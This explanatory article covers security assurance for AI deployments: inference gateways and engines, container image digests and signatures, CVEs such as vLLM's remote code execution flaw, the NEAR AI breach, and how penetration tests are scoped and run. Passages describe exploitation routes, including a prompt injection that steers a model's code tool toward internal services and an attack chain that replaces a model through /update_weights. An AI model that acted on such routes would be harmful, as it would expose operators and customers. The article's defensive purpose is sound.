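# Penetration Testing, Vulnerability Disclosure and Signed Container Images for AI Deployments

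## What is an AI deployment made of, and what does security assurance mean for it?

An AI deployment is a trained model together with the software and machines that let people use it over a network. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which an ordinary program must load before the model can run. Other programs around it check credentials, route traffic and keep records, and attackers can break into any of them much as they break into a bank's website. Security assurance means gathering evidence about how well the whole deployment would resist attack.

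Organisations gather that evidence in three main ways. In a penetration test, they hire outsiders to attack the system for a limited time and report how they got in. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they invite strangers to report flaws privately, and they publish the details after fixing the flaws. They also use signatures and lists of components to check where their software came from and what it contains.

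### The path of one request

Suppose an employee types a question into a company chatbot. The chatbot's server usually sends it first to an AI gateway, a proxy that passes requests to one or more models and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM is an open-source example. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway first checks that the request's "virtual key", a secret string sent with it, is valid and within its budget. Then it compares recent traffic with the limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. A router picks one of several copies of the requested model, retrying on another copy if the first fails, and the gateway translates the request into the format the model's provider expects. It does its record-keeping after the answer has gone back to the user.

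The gateway holds a virtual key for each user or team, as well as the company's own keys for every provider behind it. Its logs are also sensitive because they may include the text of prompts, and LiteLLM can send them to outside monitoring tools such as Langfuse and Datadog. Operators can turn on redaction of messages and of details about the key's owner, but LiteLLM can redact the owner's details for only some logging tools.

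If the company runs its own model, the request goes on to an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the answer. In the open-source engine vLLM, according to its *Architecture Overview*, an API server process receives the request, splits the text into tokens and loads any images or video. It passes the result to an engine core process, which schedules what runs at each step and sends the work to GPU workers. The workers hold the weights and do the arithmetic, with one process for each GPU. A machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes: the API server, the engine core and four workers.

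Large models are spread over more hardware. vLLM's developers give the example of a 405-billion-parameter model, whose roughly 810 GB of weights they divide among 16 GPUs. When the GPUs are in different machines, traffic between them is unencrypted by default, and the PyTorch component that carries part of it accepts connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM's *Security* page recommends keeping these machines on an isolated network.

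The engine can also require its own API key. In the example in Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a request without the key returns error 401 and a request with a wrong key returns 403. The key guards only addresses that begin with /v1 and a few similar prefixes, so these refusals don't mean the whole server is protected. The same server offers /invocations, which runs the same model for anyone who can reach it, without a key. Depending on the configuration, it may also offer /pause, which halts the service, and /update_weights, which can change the model itself. vLLM's developers tell operators not to rely on the key alone and to put the engine behind a reverse proxy, an intermediary server that forwards only the addresses the operator chooses to expose.

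### From the running program back to its source

A single command that names the container image `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` can start vLLM. The command starts a container, an isolated process with its own file system. The files come from the image, which Docker's *What is an image?* defines as a package of all the files, libraries and settings that a container needs.

An image consists of layers, each a set of changes to the file system. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives the example of a Python application with separate layers for basic commands, the Python runtime, the list of required packages, the packages themselves, and the application's own code. Nobody can alter a layer once it exists, but anyone can add another on top. vLLM's *Using Docker* tells operators who need audio support to add one, so the image a company runs may combine the project's work with the company's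 own.

A registry is a server that stores and distributes images. vLLM's official image is on Docker Hub. NVIDIA runs a registry at nvcr.io, and its catalogue also offers models and deployment templates. NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide* states that all software in the catalogue is scanned for known vulnerabilities and accidentally included private keys.

The word `latest` in vLLM's command is a tag, a name that its owner can move to a different image. If a developer pushes a second image under the same tag, the registry moves the tag from the first image to the second, as Google Cloud's *Container concepts* explains. The same command can therefore start different software on different days. Kubernetes' *Images*, part of the manual for a system that runs containers across many machines, warns that even a single service can end up running old and new code at the same time under one name.

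A digest removes the ambiguity. It is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two files that produce the same string. Under the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The Open Container Initiative, which sets the standard for image formats, uses digests to identify content, and an operator can write `image@sha256:...` in place of a tag. If a reference contains both, Kubernetes uses only the digest. A single tag often covers versions for several kinds of processor, and as Docker's *Image digests* points out, each version has its own digest while the list that links them has another. Two people can therefore correctly quote different digests for the same tag.

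A digest fixes the bytes, but showing who made them takes a digital signature. The signer combines the digest with a private key to produce a short value, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that digest. Keyless signing, a newer variant, replaces the stored key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login. NVIDIA signs every image in its catalogue and says the signature shows that the container comes from a trusted source and that nobody has tampered with it. Checking the signature would reveal any tampering after signing, but the customer still has to judge whether the source deserves trust. That depends partly on whether NVIDIA has kept its private key secret.

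The release pipeline is the automated system that collects source code and third-party packages, builds them into an image and publishes it to the registry. NVIDIA's process includes scanning the code for known flaws and passwords accidentally left in it, feeding malformed input to the running program, penetration testing, and reviewing a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. An automated check blocks software that fails the company's security requirements, though NVIDIA is still extending this check to all of its enterprise AI products.

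The packages that the pipeline collects matter as much as the program's own code because they run with the same privileges. vLLM's standard image for NVIDIA hardware runs by default as root, the account that can do anything inside the container. vLLM's developers keep this default for compatibility with older setups, but they offer a restricted account as an option.

The model weights usually arrive separately from the container image. vLLM's example command mounts a folder of downloaded models from the host machine into the container, so the image's digest and signature do not cover them. NVIDIA has begun to sign models as well and aims eventually to sign every model in its catalogue.

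### How a known flaw gets a name and a score

A flaw found in published software normally receives a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. CVE-2026-22778 is a flaw in vLLM that allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run their own commands on the server over the network.

The attacker first sent a broken image. The library that reads images failed, and vLLM returned an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers have to guess where it is. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the leak reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker then sent a malicious video. This made a decoder in the OpenCV and FFmpeg libraries, which vLLM's developers had not written, write past the end of the memory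 set aside for it. With the leaked address, the attacker could use this to take over the program. The flaw was present from vLLM version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

A flaw usually also gets a CVSS score from 0 to 10, and this one has 9.8. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22778*, the record at Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists the factors behind the score. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, the attack is not complex and needs no login, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. In the current versions of the scale, NVD lists scores up to 3.9 as low, up to 6.9 as medium, up to 8.9 as high, and from 9.0 as critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives similar reasons for the company's "Critical" rating, namely that the attack needs neither a login nor any action by a user.

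The score measures a flaw's technical severity in general, according to the description of the standard that SecurityWeek quotes. The danger to a particular company depends on its set-up. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an entry in a dependency-scanning database, describes an attack through a server that runs a video model, so a company serving a text-only model to its own staff was probably at much less risk than 9.8 suggests. But the entry also lists /invocations as a way in, and vLLM's API key doesn't protect that address, so companies that had set a key were still exposed.

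Some flaws can be exploited without sending the server a request. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) describes one in vLLM, present from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. While loading a model, vLLM ran Python code from the model's repository without checking whether the operator's settings allowed it. An attacker only had to influence the repository or folder that the model came from, so a firewall around the engine would not have stopped the code from running.

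### Evidence for a stated claim

The most useful of the several definitions of assurance collected by NIST, the US standards body, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about security has been or will be achieved. According to its notes, assurance normally relates to specific claims, and people obtain it by methods that generate credible evidence. A stricter definition in the same glossary, under *System Assurance*, requires justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. That seems out of reach for software like vLLM. A tester could have spent weeks on version 0.14.0 and found nothing, even though it contained a critical flaw.

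So it helps to write the claim down. Evidence can support or undermine the claim "Nobody without a valid key can run commands on our inference server", but "Our AI platform is secure" is too vague for that. NIST's *assurance case* also requires spelling out the argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions it relies on. For example, the 401 refusal is good evidence that one address demands a key. To extend that to the whole server, the operator has to assume that every other address demands one too, and writing that assumption down lets somebody else check it.

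The activities in the table produce evidence on different questions. The last column applies each one to an image that contains vLLM 0.14.0 and the flaw CVE-2026-22778. GitLab's entry for the flaw is dated 2 February 2026.

| Activity | Question | What it could have told an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | What could a skilled attacker do here in the time available? | Perhaps the flaw itself, if the testers tried malformed images and videos; more easily, that /invocations was open |
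| Vulnerability disclosure | What have other people noticed? | Nothing until somebody found the flaw and reported it; then the details and the fix |
| Dependency scanning | Which known flaws are present? | Nothing until the flaw entered the scanner's database; a match from then on |
| Image signature | Who vouched for these exact bytes? | The same answer before and after, because the bytes had not changed |

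A good result in one row is little evidence about the others. An image with a valid signature can contain a critical flaw, and a clean scan can miss a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Digests help connect the evidence across rows. If a test report gives the target as `vllm-openai:latest`, a reader six months later cannot tell which software the testers attacked, but if it records the digest, the reader can compare that directly with what is running now.

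### Testing the system and red-teaming the model

Red-teaming a model means trying to make it behave badly, for instance by prompting it to give dangerous instructions. Testing the serving system means trying to break into the software and machines around the model. These are mostly separate jobs. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-22778 in the same way however well the model behaves, and a server that nobody can break into may still be running a model that gives dangerous instructions.

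When a model can act, an attacker may be able to achieve the same result through the model as through an ordinary software flaw. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, is a familiar flaw in web software. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* records a case in vLLM, which the developers fixed in version 0.14.1. To limit this kind of attack through links to pictures and videos, vLLM's developers recommend a list of permitted domains. vLLM also has an optional demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model, in a container that has network access by default. A user, or a web page that the model reads, can supply text that steers the model into writing hostile code, which is known as prompt injection. From the container, that code may be able to reach the company's internal services, including the unprotected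 PyTorch connections between GPU machines, or the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs running on the machine.

A red team would record this as a successful prompt injection, and a penetration tester would record it as a missing network barrier. Both would be right, but adding the barrier is the stronger remedy. Training the model to resist such text makes the attack less likely to succeed, while cutting the container off from the internal network closes this route whatever code the model writes. A tester can also check the barrier directly by running code in the container and trying to connect.

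## How have attackers got into AI-serving systems?

The public record contains many more flaws than break-ins. Researchers who find a flaw in an inference engine usually publish it, whereas a company may not notice a break-in, or may say little about how the attackers got in. Most of the cases below are therefore flaws that an attacker could have exploited. The breach at NEAR AI in November 2026 and the theft of prompts from three other providers that year were actual attacks.

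### Servers that demand no login

Attackers don't need a software flaw if the operator has put a server on the open internet without a login. In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are network addresses where AI software responds to strangers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses any request sent without a password or key.

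Mysterium sells VPNs, so it benefits from alarm about exposed machines. A count made from outside may also include students' experiments, or decoys that other researchers have set up to watch attackers. A scanner can misjudge real servers too, because vLLM's API key guards only some of a server's addresses and the result would depend on which one the scanner tried. The figure is probably best read as the number of servers worth checking, which is larger than the number a stranger could take over.

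The security company Intruder searched for exposed AI servers using certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. The team reported in The Hacker News (2026) that the logs led to just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. Many of these were running Ollama, a popular program for serving open models on one's own hardware. The researchers sent the word "Hello" to Ollama servers that listed a model. A reply proves that strangers can use the model, which is better evidence than a missing login page. The team also found over 90 exposed chatbot installations in sectors including government, marketing and finance, where outsiders could change the prompts and workflows. One installation had tools for writing files and interpreting code, and Intruder thought an attacker could probably have used them to run code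 on the server. The method misses servers without certificates, including many home-made ones.

Part of the explanation is that some developers leave logins to other software. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) traces requests for a built-in login in Ollama. In September 2024 a contributor offered working code for one, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested putting a proxy in front of the program instead. Several more proposals stalled or got the same answer in early 2025. The founder reasoned that operators use many different login systems, so Ollama should concentrate on serving models and leave logins to established proxies such as nginx. This works well for careful operators, but one who opens the server to the network and forgets the proxy has no built-in login to fall back on.

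A login with a well-known password is hardly better than none. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tried the example administrator key from LiteLLM's documentation, "sk-1234", on 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, and 294 accepted it. In Wiz's tests, using the key exposed the keys for the model providers behind the gateway and gave access to cloud accounts. A survey that only checked whether a login was required would have counted all 294 as protected.

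The damage is worse when the open address can do more than answer questions. A flaw in a management function of Bifrost, another AI gateway, let anyone who could reach the gateway run commands on the machine, but only if the operator had switched off the login for management functions. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-90898, fixed in transports/v2.1.0.

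### Data that runs as code when a program loads it

When programs exchange data, the sender converts objects in its memory to bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the objects from those bytes, a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can store almost any object because a pickle is a small program for rebuilding the object. Its instructions can make Python look up a function by name and call it. Ordinary pickles use this to create objects such as dates, but a hostile sender can choose a function that runs commands on the receiving machine. Python calls the function while loading the pickle, so inspecting the message after loading it is too late to prevent the attack. JSON, a common alternative, can hold only plain data such as text, numbers and lists, so loading it cannot call a function.

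In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, unpickled messages from a network connection that accepted them from anyone. The toolkit passed messages with the ZeroMQ library, using a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. According to Oligo Security, the flaw was in the toolkit's default way of running a model. The project had about 200 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, when the researchers found the flaw, and more than 5,000 three months later.

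The researchers then found nearly identical code in several other inference engines. Lumelsky (2025) calls this pattern ShadowMQ and explains that it spread because developers copied whole files from one project to another with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an open-source engine, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server. The evidence of copying is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA. Their programmers may have made the same mistake independently, since the function is convenient and, as Lumelsky points out, documentation rarely warns about it.

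| Project | Identifier | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine core without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
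| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

These repairs are not equally strong. Meta and Modular stopped using pickle on the connection, so a hostile message can no longer exploit it there. NVIDIA's check confirms that a message's sender holds a secret key, so it protects the server only while the key stays secret.

The copying also left some affected products without a public identifier for the flaw. A CVE number belongs to a named product, so a company running SGLang would not have been warned by the one assigned to vLLM's flaw in May 2025, although SGLang contained the same dangerous lines. Lumelsky calls known flaws that persist without a number "shadow vulnerabilities".

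Oligo demonstrated remote code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but Lumelsky reports no attack that used these flaws. He reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers. That number is hard to interpret because many other programs use ZeroMQ, often without pickle, and Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack. The mistake has persisted, and in October 2026 OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) recorded unsafe deserialisation in LMCache, a caching add-on for inference engines.

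### Memory errors and media files

A running program reserves blocks of memory for its data. Python checks that each write stays inside its block, but C and C++, which programmers choose for speed, mostly leave that check to the programmer. If the check is missing, incoming data can overwrite adjacent memory, which usually crashes the program. An attacker who knows the memory layout can sometimes choose data that makes the program run the attacker's instructions.

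llama.cpp, a C/C++ engine that many people use to run models on their own machines, has an optional component called the RPC server, which spreads a model over several computers. The computers send each other tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work with. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in how this server copied tensors. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check if the destination tensor had no elements, and the copy then landed in memory it should never have touched. The server has no login, and anyone who could connect could also learn where its blocks of memory were. Min P. Hong of the company SEWORKS found the flaw. The developers released the fix on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck published the details.

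ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. Faisal gives 9.8, presumably on the older version 3. Both scores are alarming, but a company that ran llama.cpp on a single machine and had never started the RPC server was not at risk. The project had called the component "fragile and insecure" in its documentation and told operators to keep it off open networks. Nobody had reported an attack by the end of November.

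An earlier flaw in the same component helps show why one inspection isn't enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), a record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an April 2026 flaw that made the server skip all its bounds checks when one field of an incoming tensor was zero. The November flaw also let an "empty" value bypass a check, but it first appeared in build b11450, well after the developers had fixed the April flaw in build b8492. A tester who examined every line of the component in April therefore could not have found it.

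A different type of flaw appeared in between. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) lists it under August. A use-after-free occurs when a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, after an attacker may have filled it with something else. llama.cpp's main server also had a use-after-free, which Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) describes as dangerous only where operators had turned on a feature that puts an idle server to sleep. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities at the hacker conference DEF CON in August.

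vLLM is written largely in Python, but that did not save it from CVE-2026-22778, the flaw in which a broken image leaked a memory address and a malicious video then took over the program. The faulty decoder was for JPEG 2000, an image format. Decoders of this sort are a traditional source of trouble. Media formats are complicated, strangers supply the files, and programmers write the decoders in C or C++ because they have to be fast. An engine that accepts only text has no need to call one. When vLLM's developers added pictures and video, they took on the flaws of libraries that most operators probably didn't know they were running.

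vLLM's own contribution was the error message. Sending a library's error text back to the user is a common programming habit and often a helpful one, and by itself this leak would have let nobody in. It became serious because it removed the main obstacle to exploiting the decoder. A reviewer who assessed the two defects separately could easily have underrated the leak.

It is unclear how many companies were at risk. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and text-only servers were at less risk. However, GitLab's advisory notes that a default installation has no login. Orca Security knew of no publicly confirmed attack when it wrote about the flaw, although a detailed technical description was already circulating.

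### The breach at NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to open models on hardware that should keep customers' requests secret even from NEAR AI. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how customers can check such a service. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running in the protected area. The customer compares it with the published fingerprints of the public source code, then encrypts the prompt and sends it.

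On 8 November 2026 an attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day. From that server the attacker reached other parts of the infrastructure, including an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from that system, in some cases with their plan and balance. The attacker also got into 18 AI agents on an old deployment outside the protected hardware and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys were in logs that the attacker could read.

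NEAR AI says that while inside the inference server, the attacker could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. It does not claim that this happened, and it found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

NEAR AI cancelled all active sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on every inference server. It then replaced its remaining credentials and contacted the users whose data it knew the attacker had reached. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that SGLang's developers had not known about it. If so, a scanner for known flaws would have missed it, and no update from the project would have helped. NEAR AI did not say in its report what kind of flaw it was, so readers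 cannot tell from the report whether the attacker had found a remnant of the pickle problem that Lumelsky described a year earlier.

The confidential hardware seems to have worked as designed. It protects data from the operator and the rest of the machine, but the attacker was running code inside the protected area, where SGLang had to decrypt requests to answer them. NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential system so that anyone can verify what is running. A customer who checked the server against them just before the attack would presumably have found a match, because the server had loaded genuine, unmodified software. The vulnerability was in that software. A valid signature on the container image would not have revealed it either, because nobody had tampered with the image.

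The confirmed thefts, however, all came from systems beyond the inference server. An inference server has to receive prompts and return answers, but it has little need for access to the account records of a deprecated chat product. Dividing the network more strictly might have confined the attacker to the requests passing through one machine. That would still have been a serious breach, but it would not have affected the 100 users and the 18 agents.

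In all of these cases the developers published the flaw by accident. Attackers can also plant their own code in a genuine project's releases. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM among that autumn's incidents.

### Stolen prompts and an unknown way in

NEAR AI detected its intruder, but three other inference providers lost data for months in 2026 and learned of it only when outsiders told them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos caught the thieves. Between July and November, its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake keys to an Amazon cloud account. The account was empty, and each key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who tried to use a key must have read that prompt.

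In the largest of the three breaches, a thief obtained a couple of hundred keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief took every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the copying must have happened where requests first arrived, ahead of the inference engine. In some cases, the thief took only hours to start testing the keys and searching the cloud account for stored files and more secrets. The same attacker appears to have been inside two providers at once.

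This evidence shows where the prompts leaked but not how the attackers got in, so outsiders can't tell what kind of flaw allowed these breaches. It also gives only a minimum number of breaches, because a thief who copied prompts but never used the planted keys would have gone undetected. Real customers' requests travelled alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

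Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which customers set so that a provider won't routinely store their prompts. The flag doesn't stop an intruder from copying traffic as it arrives. OpenRouter, a gateway company that passes requests to many providers, removed three providers after the report and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. It had not named the three by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They may not be the same three that Dragos found breached, because OpenRouter was also acting on evidence that some providers had broken their own data policies. OpenRouter is now adapting the planted-key method for continuous use. Endpoints that lost zero-retention status must pass validation to regain it.

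## How does a third-party penetration test of an AI platform work?

A company that serves AI models can hire penetration testers to try the attacks described above before a real intruder does. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. NIST published it for US federal agencies, and private companies can follow it voluntarily. The guide is older than Docker and today's language models, but its advice on permission, records and repairs needs little change. For the parts specific to AI, testers can use free guidance from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation.

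Suppose a company rents machines from a cloud provider and uses Kubernetes to run an AI gateway and an inference engine on them. Several customers, or tenants, share the system. The company serves some open models itself, and its gateway forwards other requests to an outside model provider.

### Choosing what to attack

The company and the testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they would want and where they would start. The attacker could be a stranger on the internet, a customer who wants to read other customers' prompts, or somebody who can alter a model that the engine downloads. The company should also consider an attacker who is already running code in the engine, as happened at NEAR AI. It makes sense to give the testers a command line inside the engine's container, because otherwise they could spend the whole test failing to break into the engine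 and learn nothing about the systems behind it.

The scope lists what the testers may attack and is based on the threat model. For this company, it should include at least the following:

| In scope | What the testers try | What the company may miss by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant separation | Log in as one test customer and request another's prompts, files and usage records | Any customer can read the others' data |
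| Administrative routes | Call /pause, /update_weights and the gateway's management functions with no key, a customer's key and well-known default keys | A stranger can stop the service or replace the model |
| Connections between GPU workers | Connect from another container and send malformed messages | An intruder anywhere in the cluster can take over the GPU machines |
| Model loading | Load a harmless test model whose repository contains code | Whoever controls a model repository can run code behind the firewall |
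| Container escape | Start inside the engine's container and try to reach the host, the Kubernetes controls and cloud credentials | One flaw in the engine exposes every customer on the machine |
| Secrets in logs | Send marked prompts and fake keys, then search the logs and monitoring tools for them | Anyone who can read the logs can collect working keys |
| Registry and release permissions | Use an ordinary developer's account to move an image tag or start a release | One stolen password lets an attacker put code on every server |

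A contract that describes the target as "the API at this web address" covers the first two rows and little else. The worker connections have no public address, an outside supplier may hold the logs, and a different department often runs the release pipeline, so all three are easy to forget. Companies also exclude things on purpose. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that an organisation considers too important to risk. That can be sensible, but readers of the final report need to know about it. OWASP's *AI security testing* asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report every untested area as a finding.

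If the company's chatbot looks up customers' documents before answering, OWASP recommends testing the search index directly, with different customers' credentials. An index that returns another customer's text fails the test even if the model doesn't use it, because the text has already crossed the boundary between customers. For tools that the model can call, OWASP similarly recommends sending forged calls directly to the gateway, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions won't stop an attacker who gets around them.

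The *AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025) sorts its 32 tests into application, model, infrastructure and data. Only six are about infrastructure, and they cover supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundaries, misuse of capabilities, poisoned fine-tuning and theft of models during development. None of the titles mentions tenants, containers or connections between workers, so a contract that refers to the guide should name these separately.

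### Permission and rules

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in many countries, so testers need written authorisation before they start. The details go into a document called the rules of engagement. According to Scarfone and colleagues, it should identify which systems the testers may and may not attack. It should also cover forbidden actions, working hours, emergency contacts, the handling of captured data and the conditions for halting the test. The testers state which network addresses they will attack from, so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real attack. If the testers find a real intruder, they should report it immediately and stop work on the affected machines while the company responds.

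The company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. If a third party owns part of the network, Scarfone and colleagues say that it must usually consent in writing too, and they say the same about machines shared by several organisations. In the example, an attempt to escape from a container could reach a host that belongs to the cloud provider. The cloud provider's published testing policy may already allow some of this work, but the testers have to check what it forbids. Hostile prompts sent through the gateway would also reach the model provider. If the model provider does not consent, the testers can replace it with a dummy server. They can still attack the gateway's handling of keys and requests, but they learn nothing about the model provider's defences.

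Penetration testers run real attacks, which can crash a service or destroy data. For the riskier tests, the company can build a copy of the platform with fictional customers. The results depend on how closely the copy resembles the original. OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection calls for the same model versions, tools, permissions and settings as in production. Recording the digests of the production container images in the rules of engagement would let both sides check that the copy runs the same images.

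### How much the testers know

In a black-box test, testers get little more than the target's address. In a grey-box test, they also get ordinary user accounts and perhaps some documentation. In a white-box test, they can also read the source code and configuration.

A black-box test is realistic because the testers, like a stranger on the internet, start with nothing. But a real attacker can spend months studying a target, while the testers may have two weeks. If they spend the first week working out which engine the company runs, the company has paid a lot for something it could have told them. The platform in the example also has paying customers, who start with valid keys, so two test accounts belonging to different customers are close to essential. The testers would probably also find more flaws per day with read access to the Kubernetes settings than without it. When a company wants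 both an outside and an inside view, Scarfone and colleagues advise doing the outside test first, before the testers learn things an outsider would not know.

The company also decides whether to tell its own staff about the test. A covert test, which only senior management knows about, is a good way to find out whether anyone notices an attack. But covert testers have to work slowly to avoid detection, and they typically get in through the most basic weaknesses and leave many others unfound. The drawback of an announced test is that administrators sometimes tighten the settings beforehand and loosen them afterwards.

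### The attack

The testers first map the system. They look for machines, open ports and software versions, and compare what they find with databases of known flaws. Then they try to exploit the most likely weaknesses. A successful exploit usually gives them new access, which they use to map the system again.

Most penetration testers look for flaws that get them further in combination than any one would alone. In the example, a tester with a customer's key might notice an error message containing the engine's internal address. If the platform lets the model run code in a container, the tester could use that container to contact the engine and call /update_weights, a route that vLLM's API key does not protect. A customer could therefore replace the model that everyone else is using, even though the error message looks trivial and the open route looks unreachable.

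The testers log each command with the time, the tool, the machine it came from and its target. The log helps the company distinguish the testers' actions from an intruder's and settle arguments about who caused an outage. When testers gain administrator rights on a critical system, they should tell the company at once instead of waiting for the report. For attacks that go through the model, OWASP asks for success rates instead of a single pass or fail, because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

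### Other kinds of testing

People sometimes use "penetration test" to mean quite different services. Suppose the company's gateway has a flaw that lets one customer fetch another's stored prompts by changing a number in a web address.

A vulnerability scanner looks only for known flaws, so it will miss a flaw that exposes customers' prompts if the company wrote that part of the gateway itself. Scanners also report only that a flaw may be present, whereas a penetration tester would retrieve a test customer's prompt as proof.

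Reviewers in a source-code audit could spot the missing check by reading the program, even on a route that no outsider would guess, but they might not know whether a proxy blocks that route in the running system. A model red team would probably miss the flaw because the request never reaches the model.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports. It can run for years and attract people with unusual skills, but nobody has promised to examine any particular part of the gateway. Participants normally rely on a public policy for permission to test and for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

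Testing companies often combine several of these services under one contract, so a report's method section is a better guide to what the testers did than its title.

### Ratings, repairs and the retest

The testers rate each finding by how much harm an attacker could do and how hard the attack would be. Unlike a general CVSS score, their rating can take the particular system into account. Then they recommend repairs. Scarfone and colleagues also want them to look for the cause behind the individual flaws. If three administrative routes are open, for example, the company can close all three, but it may also need somebody to review new routes each time it upgrades the engine.

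After the repairs, the testers repeat the attacks. Scarfone and colleagues note that the team can verify the repairs only by repeating the original test exactly. They mention a cheaper but riskier alternative, in which the responsible staff sign a document listing the repairs they have made. A programmer may believe that a route is closed when a second path to it is still open.

Even a successful retest only describes the system on the date it was tested. Scarfone and colleagues suggested that a yearly penetration test might be enough, with cheaper scans in between. A yearly test seems too infrequent for a company that upgrades its inference engine every few weeks, since an upgrade can introduce a new flaw, as happened with llama.cpp.

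### A real report: Google Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container in a virtual machine that Intel's TDX hardware isolates from the rest of the host. A verification service checks a signed description of the machine and issues a token, which the container presents to a cloud provider to access encrypted data. In 2025 Google hired the security company NCC Group to assess a new version that worked with Intel's verification service and with Amazon's cloud. The report is unusually useful because NCC Group published all 45 pages, including the minor findings.

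*Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes a test of the exchange with the verification services, the settings of the virtual machine, and the Launcher, the program that starts the customer's container. It specifies the Launcher version (0.3.2) and the exact operating system release. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on the work between 5 May and 2 June. They attacked the running system and could also read the Launcher's source code, so this was close to a white-box test.

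Intel TDX was out of scope, although the isolation of the whole service depends on it. The consultants still reported no significant limitations, because the "Limitations" heading covers only obstacles during the agreed work. Someone who reads only that line could easily assume that nothing important was left untested. The report is also inconsistent about where the tests took place. The summary describes a production environment with some pre-production features, but a later page lists the environment only as "Pre-production".

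The team reported seven low-severity findings and five informational ones, with none rated medium or higher. Several of the ratings depend on the design of the service. For example, the root user in the container was also root on the virtual machine, so an attacker who escaped from the container would immediately control the machine. Pey and colleagues rated this as low because each machine runs only one container, which already has access to the confidential data. On the shared Kubernetes machines in the example above, the same setting would deserve a much higher rating.

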